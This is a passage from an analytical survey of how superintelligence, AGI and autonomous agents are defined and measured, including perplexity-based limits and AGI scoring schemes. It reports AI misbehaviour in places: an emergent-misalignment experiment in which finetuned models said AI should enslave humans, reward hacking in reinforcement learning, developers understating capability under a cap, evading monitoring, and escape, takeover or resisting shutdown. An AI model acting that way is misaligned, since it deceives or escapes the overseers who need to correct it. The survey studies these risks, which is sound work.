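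Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, gave a reply in a 2023 essay on governing superintelligence. In the extract in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they warn against watering down the focus on the most powerful systems by applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". Requiring a licence and an international inspection might be reasonable for a superintelligence but absurd for a spelling checker. If the same rules had to cover both, legislators would probably weaken them to suit the spelling checker.

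This justifies a separate category for the strictest rules, and a regulator who finds a superintelligence has good reason to stop the project. But it does not justify making superintelligence the only category, because falling short of superintelligence is little evidence that a system is safe.

### Learning and competence

In the second chapter of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objects that the standard definition, from Good onwards, confuses the ability to learn with the ability to do things. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, though the child may know very little, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do, even if the expert has stopped learning. Definitions of superintelligence refer to the expert's kind of intelligence, but many fears about it concern the child's.

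In humans, expertise and the ability to learn usually come together, because people become experts only by learning. AI developers can separate them by training a system, stopping the training, and releasing a version whose parameters no longer change. Drexler sees this as a possible means of control, because developers can decide what a system learns and when.

Luuk suggests measuring the difference by giving two systems access to the same knowledge and computing budget and having each propose a ranked list of hypotheses. The more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses pass an agreed experimental test more often, with extra credit for ranking the good ones near the top. A system that did better only because it had read more would not count as more intelligent.

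Defenders of Bostrom's wording can reply that safety depends on performance. A system that can outwit every security team is dangerous as soon as it is released, however it acquired that skill. A fixed system may also pose a danger in the long run, because if it is superhuman at AI research, it could train a successor that knows more. Good originally made this point about machines that design machines.

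Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves out systems that have few skills but can learn quickly. A system that starts the week knowing almost nothing, but can learn any skill to a superhuman level within days, would not meet the definition until the end of the week, although it would be better to act at the start. Such a system also needs different safeguards. Evaluators can test a system with fixed skills and expect the results to hold for a while, but a fast learner's results may be out of date by the time they are reported.

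### Two senses of "intelligence" in one argument

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon dispute both the argument for catastrophe and the way its supporters use the word "intelligence". *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?* (2022) concerns two of the argument's claims, that superintelligent AI would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The latter, known as the orthogonality thesis, supports the second premise above.

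Müller and Cannon argue that the claim about losing control of AI requires *general* intelligence, the broad ability that lets humans dominate other species and includes reflecting on what to pursue. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A system with only instrumental intelligence might pursue a ridiculous goal forever, but it is less obvious that it would outmanoeuvre humanity. General intelligence might enable it to do so, but the system could then also notice that its goal was ridiculous. They conclude that the argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between premises, and otherwise has at least one false premise.

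A system that can reflect on a goal may still keep it, however. Rendall and colleagues consider the suggestion that a superintelligence would adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. They reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights, and that a system might recognise those insights without acting on them. Many intelligent people, for example, commit fraud even though they understand why it is wrong.

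Supporters of the argument can also use the instrumental meaning throughout. Planning, persuasion, engineering and deception are all skills at finding means to ends, and a system far better than people at all of them might win a conflict without considering whether its goal was worthwhile, just as a chess program already wins games. Müller and Cannon could fairly answer that chess has fixed rules, whereas someone competing in the real world has to judge which considerations matter, and it would be odd for a system to do this well about everything except its own goals. Such a system is still possible, though, and training might well produce odd minds.

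So the objection weakens a short version of the argument, in which orthogonality seems to follow from the meaning of "intelligence". A longer version needs evidence about the goals that real training produces. Müller and Cannon do not conclude that AI is safe, and say that instrumental AI carries risks that do not depend on this argument.

### Defining what nobody can imagine

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote him asking how people can "constructively define something" that, by hypothesis, they "cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues take this as one of his reasons for discounting the threat, and reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real risk.

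That answers the inference about risk better than the question about definitions. Someone who warned of invisible weapons in 1700 would have been right, but could not have defined them well enough to write a useful law against them.

A better answer is that people can define an ability by its results without imagining how a system achieves them. A beginner cannot imagine the moves a grandmaster will make, but can define "beats me at chess" exactly and check whether it happens. Bostrom's definition works the same way in any domain where people can recognise better performance, such as proofs, engineering and forecasts. It may not work for general wisdom, which Bostrom included in 1998, because people might mistake a vastly superior mind's wise advice for an error.

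Fearon's worry applies more strongly to claims about what a superintelligence would do. Rendall and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's view that it would have the powers traditionally ascribed to gods. They add that guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. If the comparison holds, no argument about countermeasures can reassure people, and no particular prediction of disaster deserves much confidence either. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligent AI. Whether he is right depends on physics and on how submarines hide, which analysts can study without imagining a superior mind.

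### Why some people drop AGI but keep superintelligence

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They call "AGI" an unhelpful term but still use "superintelligence", which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

"Vastly" and "nearly all" are no more precise than anything in the definitions of AGI, but the bar for superintelligence is so high that people with different definitions will disagree about fewer systems. For example, a system that outperforms 99% of professionals in 60% of occupations, but only 20% of professionals in the rest, is AGI on some definitions and not on others, while none of the definitions above would count it as a superintelligence.

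The term also suits their subject, which is rivalry between states. They propose that states deter each other from bidding for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage such projects. In this contest, a government fears a machine that can outthink its best scientists and strategists, and AI at the level of an ordinary worker would not obviously be able to do that. But a threat of sabotage has to take effect before a rival succeeds, so states would need a warning sign that comes earlier than superintelligence to decide when to act.

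### What a ban on superintelligence would forbid

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

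Read as a law, which it was never meant to be, this would give clear answers in some cases and not in others:

| Project | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A theorem prover better than every mathematician | No, because it covers one domain |
| AI that matches an average person at every cognitive task | No, because it does not outperform all humans |
| AI far better than everyone at all cognitive tasks except two | Unclear, because of "essentially all" |
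| A million human-level copies that work as one organisation | Unclear, because someone must decide whether to test one copy or all of them together |
| Research on AI that improves itself, with superintelligence as its declared aim | Probably, because the ban covers development |
| The same research with a different declared aim | Unclear until someone sees what it produces |

The word "development" avoids the problem Hernández identified in bans that define AI by an extinction that has yet to happen. But a developer may not know how capable a system will be until training is over, so an official who wants to stop development in time has to judge intentions or use a proxy.

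The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, had already proposed computing power as a proxy. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) calls for hard national and international limits on it, verified through security features in hardware. The limits are meant to prevent "superhuman general-purpose AI", which would outperform people across mental work generally as decisively as existing programs already do in a few fields. The comparison helps to pin down "significantly". No human now has a realistic chance of winning a match against the best chess programs, and Aguirre's standard extends that gap to thinking in general. But limits on computing power share the weaknesses of the old export controls. For example, a developer could train a very large model and use its answers to train a small one, which would appear to comply unless the rule counted the computation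 used for both.

In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to rebrand AI across federal agencies as "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). If an American statute banned "superintelligence" without defining it, people could now argue that Congress had banned AI. Maas's point about ordinary meaning therefore applies here too, and legislators would have to write the high threshold into the statute.

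### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

In the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a gradual limit on superintelligence instead of a ban. They wrote that limits on how smart it becomes relative to people should change over time, and that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

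They think that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Unlike Bostrom's argument, this reason does not depend on the premise about mistaken goals, so Müller and Cannon's objection does not apply to it.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey, or what would happen if one did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

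### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman point to perplexity as a measure of progress, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI systems get most of their intelligence from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of data. How well a model predicts should therefore track progress better than a collection of separate tests.

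A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well these probabilities predict the actual text, and lower is better. If a text has three tokens and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this, 4, so the model did as well as if it had chosen at random among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave all three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

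Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In the example, the loss falls from about 1.39 to 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

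The measure has two advantages over a limit on computing power. A developer can know the loss before the later stages of training, and the loss falls when engineers find a more efficient way to train, which a count of arithmetic operations would not reflect. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes Pachocki's proposal, under which companies would not cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to monitor AI behaviour.

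But perplexity doesn't compare AI with people, and the first principle is about how smart AI becomes "relative to people". Comparing the two at next-token prediction would not help, because Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people did worse even than small models that nobody would call superintelligent. Someone would instead have to work out which abilities go with which loss, and so far people have learned this only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart.

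### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs and so teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of general capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his results for four OpenAI models:

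| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed never to build a model with a loss below 0.89, they could still have built o1 and o3. The rule would have stopped only GPT-4.5, which is less capable than either. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, even though their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.

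The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can change the number by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. Under a limit, they would have a reason to make a model look worse than it is, perhaps by leaving out training text that resembles the test. Outsiders could not compare even honest companies' figures, because each company tests its models on its own private code. The number also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, as thezvi points out. In the earlier example, a model gave a short text a probability of 1/64 and scored a perplexity of 4. With the same overall probability, the perplexity would be 8 if the text were two tokens long and 2 if it were six, even though the model predicted the text equally well. Researchers can correct for this by measuring surprise per character, but not for the differences between private test sets.

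The third drawback is that if a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". This objection is serious because systems trained that way may find unintended ways to earn rewards, so a rule meant to keep AI under control would favour the stage of training where that problem arises.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress, using open weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this result held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that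 it would hold, especially because companies with no other way to improve their models might find more gains outside pretraining than they have so far.

Perplexity is still useful. A large fall in loss probably means that a more capable model is coming, and a company could treat it as a reason for extra tests. Kaplan wants to combine perplexity with measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are specific abilities, and a system could have either while falling far short of superintelligence.

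## Human-level and mind-like AI

Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with human performance. Many people would begin to worry when AI matched that performance, well before it was far better. They call such a system human-level AI, AGI or a machine that really thinks, and tend to picture a mind like a person's. That picture combines three claims: the system is conscious or truly understands, it has the human range of abilities, and it is one self with beliefs and goals.

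A system can apparently have humanlike abilities without a humanlike mind, since today's language models perform well without learning as people do. It is easy to assume that a machine that fits one of the three descriptions would fit the others, because a healthy adult fits all three. Early definitions encouraged this assumption. In 1997 Mark Gubrud described AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Morris and colleagues (2023), in the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, see no need for the comparison with brains.

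### Whether a machine understands

The philosopher John Searle coined the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He argued against it by imagining a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes against his rules and passes back other shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

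How people reply to Searle depends on what they think understanding is. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes three main views. Behaviourists judge understanding by competence, so they would say the room understands Chinese. Functionalists look at how internal states are organised, and may say that the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese even though the man does not. Others hold that symbols get their meaning from perception and action, so the room might need cameras and arms to understand Chinese.

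Whether or not Searle is right, he stipulated that the answers were perfect. If the questions were about breaking into a bank's computers, the answers would work just as well. The claim that AI "doesn't really understand" may therefore be true without being a reason to expect AI to fail.

People disagree in similar ways about current systems. Nguyen contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who believes that language models understand and can have experiences as people do, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has said that AI is not as smart as a household cat. The disagreement is partly about which facet of intelligence counts. Both sides can point to examples, since the same kind of system can solve research-level mathematics problems and then wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.9.

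### One claim without the others

A mouse is probably conscious, though its abilities are far narrower than a human's. A mouse still has goals, but a device that felt warmth and did nothing about it would be conscious without any. Nobody knows how to build such a device or how to check whether it feels anything, but the idea of feeling warmth doesn't require having goals.

A company could cover the human range of abilities with separate programs for speech, vision, mathematics and writing, each of which starts afresh with every request. Together they might match an educated adult on every test without sharing a memory or an aim. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model.

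A chess program comes close to being a single self in the relevant sense. It keeps one representation of the board and chooses every move to win. But it can only play chess, and few people think it is conscious.

The argument that a superintelligence would take over requires a system with goals and enough ability to defeat human resistance. It doesn't assume that the system has experiences, which supports Karnofsky's decision to set consciousness aside. It also doesn't require the full human range of abilities, since a system could be bad at music and still outwit a security team. It does require something like a weak form of the claim about one self, in that the system's aims must stay stable long enough to direct many actions. Misuse doesn't require the system to have stable aims, because the person who misuses it supplies the aim.

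Consciousness matters more to how bad an outcome would be. Bostrom imagines a future economy full of technological marvels with nobody left to experience them, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Someone who thought the machines had rich and happy lives might consider that future a smaller loss. If developers ran billions of systems that suffered, this could be a moral catastrophe even with people firmly in control. This argument requires that machines can be conscious, but not that they are powerful.

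### Drexler's mind-shaped slot

Researchers who study advanced AI know that it need not resemble a person, so they often model it as a rational agent, a system that chooses whatever actions best serve its goals. In the fifth chapter of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that this model is still too closely based on the human mind. Rational-agent models began as idealised descriptions of human decision-making. They leave out human values and limits but keep the role that a mind plays in guiding decisions, which Drexler calls "an inherently mind-shaped slot".

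Bostrom warned against picturing AI as human, arguing that human minds form a tiny cluster in the vast space of possible minds. Drexler replied that minds themselves form a tiny cluster in a larger space of intelligent systems.

Drexler explains the mistake by pointing to biology. Minds evolved to guide animals, which have to stay alive, learn from experience and act on their own behalf. Engineers can build AI systems that do none of these things. He lists five assumptions about advanced AI that fit organisms better than software. The last column of the table below adds a fear that each assumption makes more natural.

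| Assumption about advanced AI | What engineers can do instead | Fear that the assumption supports |
|---|---|---|
| It exists as an individual | Coordinate many components | A single AI takes control |
| It learns from its own experience | Train it on data pooled from many sources | It grows more dangerous after release |
| It develops by modifying itself | Construct it and issue updates | It changes beyond its makers' understanding |
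| It exists continuously | Start it when someone needs it | It resists being switched off |
| It pursues goals in the wider world | Give it specific tasks | It seeks power |

Drexler illustrates intelligence outside the slot with a coordinated pool of AI resources that does theoretical physics, discusses its work in ordinary language, designs spacecraft and automates the development of better AI. Most people would call this general, high-level AI. In his view, though, none of these jobs differs fundamentally from translating or playing games, which people already leave to systems they don't regard as minds. He also denies that human-like skills bring human-like goals. People have ambitions for their whole lives, but a system does not naturally acquire such an ambition by learning limited tasks, however many it learns.

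Drexler concedes that others have made a persuasive case that mind-like superintelligence is an "attractor", something that AI systems may tend towards by design or by accident. But he thinks many possible systems would not be drawn towards it.

That is a good objection to treating a scheming agent as the only form advanced AI could take. It is weaker as a forecast, because companies have reasons to prefer some possible systems over others. Drexler, comparing organisms with software, describes continuity and agency in the wider world as "optional" for software, and customers may well pay for them. An assistant that remembers last month's work and carries on overnight is more useful than one that starts again each morning. Drexler expected research on human-like learning to continue partly because human-like abilities have practical value, and he warned that it brings special risks.

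### Models as cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans move further from describing AI as a mind. They compare large models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered.

A market price shows how this works. If a mine floods and tin becomes scarce, the price rises, and manufacturers on other continents use less tin without hearing about the mine. The price condenses what many people know into one number. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of text and pictures, and a user who asks it for a contract or a recipe draws on what thousands of strangers wrote. On this view, asking whether a model has beliefs is as misplaced as asking whether a price does. The important questions are social, such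 as who gains and loses power, whether culture becomes more uniform, and whether people will keep producing the knowledge that the models depend on.

The comparison fits the products that companies now sell less well than it fits a model that has only learned to predict text. After reinforcement learning, a model can explore an unfamiliar computer game and work out how to win, which a library cannot do. A new proof from the theorem prover also does more than pass on what people already knew, although it builds on their mathematics.

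If AI is a technology like markets and bureaucracies, a sudden revolt by a single machine becomes less plausible, but the gradual disempowerment of humans does not. Markets and bureaucracies have no minds, yet they can produce results that nobody chose and that no individual can stop.

### When mental words predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett offered a way to describe things in mental terms without first settling what underlies those terms. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will do what its maker built it to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and asks what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. Nobody could predict a chess computer's next move from its voltages, and few people could from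 its code, but any decent player can predict that it will capture an undefended queen.

Dennett thought that if people can reliably predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it, then it really does have beliefs, in the only sense that matters. A safety researcher can describe a system in terms of goals and character without agreeing with him, as long as the description helps them predict things that a list of the system's tasks would miss.

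One experiment suggests that training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. Another copy, trained on the same kind of insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as a computer security class, showed no such change.

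If training had taught only a habit of writing bad code, the two copies should have behaved alike on everything else. The difference makes sense if the examples also taught the model what sort of assistant it was playing, either one that betrays its users or one that helps them teach. But this explanation came after a surprising result, and explaining behaviour by character is easier than predicting it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) offers better evidence. It identifies patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and uses them to predict, before training, which data will strengthen a trait.

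These findings are evidence that models are more than a store of other people's text. They don't establish that a model has a lasting self, because the same model can play different characters at different times, and a modest amount of further training can change its usual character. Like the chess computer's tendency to capture undefended queens, the findings also have no bearing on consciousness.

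### DeepMind's levels

Most attempts to make AGI testable focus on the range of human abilities. Morris and colleagues classify systems by performance and generality. An "emerging" system performs roughly as well as an unskilled person, and the paper placed the chatbots of 2023 at this level. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The theorem prover would be superhuman and narrow.

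The scheme replaces a single threshold with several, which makes progress easier to describe. But a general system has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include. A system that performs at the 99th percentile on six out of ten tasks and cannot do the other four might count as a virtuoso. If evaluators then split each of the four failed tasks into two, the same system would pass only six out of fourteen and no longer qualify.

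### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI system as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It divides this standard into ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well at one memory test tend to do well at others, the tests probably draw on a common ability.

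Each ability is worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
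| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
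| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from sight and hearing. The scale also stops at the level of a proficient adult, so a model that settles famous conjectures gets the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5. A theorem prover might earn those 10 points, 2 more for deduction and very little else.

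The total score can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage scores 90%, as does a system with nine-tenths of the marks for every ability. The second system could work as an office assistant, with some mistakes, but the first would forget its colleagues and have to relearn the job every day. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects more generally that an ordinary average can hide the complete absence of one ability behind strength in another.

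One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root. The evenly skilled system still scores 90%, but the forgetful one now scores zero. But if the forgetful system's memory improved from 0% to 1% of the human standard, its overall score would rise from zero to 63%, although it would still forget almost everything. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which seems better for anyone who doesn't need a single number.

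Developers can also disguise a missing ability. For example, a model that stores no memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it is inefficient and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

A deeper difficulty is that the ten abilities describe how test results correlate in people. A few tests can measure a broad ability in people because someone who passes them can usually do similar things. Machines may not follow the same pattern, so passing the same tests is weaker evidence that an AI system can do things it wasn't tested on.

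The psychological origin does have an advantage. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, earlier theory fixed the ten domains in advance, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing a favoured system fail it. The paper also observes that the definition omits autonomous agency and leaves open whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it. A system could therefore score 100% with no goals or with dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI able to cause a pandemic could arrive before AGI.

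### Later results and the claim that AGI has arrived

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, in a note attached to Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*.

More recent models do have results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and has to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. More than a third of the higher score depended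 on preserving that reasoning, so anyone who asks whether "the model" has human-level ability has to decide whether the preserved reasoning is part of it. ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society notes that neither named a definition or a test.

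Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped popularise the term AGI, called such announcements premature (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). According to a Chinese account of the same interview, he added that Astra does not seem to meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which he takes to be the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work (凤凰网, 2026, *DeepMind联合创始人警告*).

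The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes the two human levels on Legg's own scale. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. In September 2026, Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He has said full AGI would follow three to six years after minimal AGI.

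A system that did everything as well as a typical office worker would count as minimal AGI, but one that wrote superb proofs and could not learn a colleague's preferences would not. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to derive general relativity. Almost every human would fail it. So even within one company, "human-level" can refer to a typical person or to humanity's greatest achievements. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, argues that this would matter less if AI's abilities rose evenly, since systems would then meet the various definitions at about the same time. Because progress is so uneven, they could meet them at very different times.

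*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* questions whether human intelligence is general, and so whether it is the right standard for AI. If it is not general, a test built around human abilities measures how closely an AI resembles one unusual species, and AI could become extremely capable without ever coming close to passing it.

### AGI as a milestone and as a contract term

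Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of general ability will bring sudden changes in the world, because economic effects would still come only as people and organisations adapt. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded. In their view, a company's announcement of AGI would not help businesses plan or help governments decide what to regulate.

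This is a strong argument against expecting an economic transformation on the day a system passes a test. It applies less well to dangers that don't depend on adoption, such as a system escaping from its developer's computers. Even in that case, the relevant threshold would be the ability to escape, which a system might reach well before it matched people at everything else.

For several years, though, AGI was a milestone in at least one agreement, between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in return for rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights covered only what came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The board could therefore have benefited OpenAI by declaring AGI and denying Microsoft access to the most valuable systems.

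The two companies reportedly also considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profit, unlike "human-level" ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. By this standard, a very popular product with limited abilities could qualify as AGI, while a machine that matched people at every mental task would not if it cost too much to run.

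In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the announcement did not specify what test the panel would use, and large payments still depended on the result. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products when the companies revised the agreement again in July 2026.

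## Autonomous agents and goal-directed systems

A machine could match people on every test of ability and still sit idle until someone asked it a question. Many people who worry about AI are therefore less concerned with how able or humanlike a system is than with how it acts. They warn about "autonomous agents", a phrase that combines planning towards objectives, which makes a system an agent, with acting without human approval, which makes it autonomous. A system can have a lot of one property and little of the other:

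| System | Does it plan towards an objective? | Does it act without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it follows a fixed rule | Yes, for years at a time |
| Chess engine that advises a player | Yes, it compares lines of play by how likely they are to win | No, the player decides whether to make the move |
| Chatbot | Unclear | Hardly, because a person decides what to do with each answer |
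| Coding agent | Yes, it breaks a job into steps and revises them when something fails | It depends on the settings |

The answers about planning follow Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which counts a system as a planner if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that promote its objectives. Writing an excellent business plan does not by itself make a chatbot a planner, because the chatbot may not have chosen its words to achieve any objective. It might do some planning as it writes, but this need not be apparent from the text.

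Autonomy is easier to observe, and people can change it without changing the model. For example, a programmer can make a coding agent ask permission for every command, then later let the same agent work alone overnight.

### Degrees of agency

Agency also comes in degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

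- Underspecification: nobody has to tell the system how to achieve its goal.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if its designers built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another, or it makes predictions over a long period.

Someone who reviews the literature with a search engine has to choose the queries, pick the papers and take notes. A system that finds and summarises the papers itself, given only the name of the subject, is more agentic than the search engine, even though the task is the same.

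The combination matters because even a thermostat has two of the four characteristics. It acts directly on the heating and aims at a measurable temperature. Chan and colleagues treat autonomy as mostly a matter of direct impact. Their example of autonomy without agency is factory robots, which can run unattended for long periods but affect only the product they are making.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead treat autonomy as one of four parts of agency, and score each part from 0 to 5:

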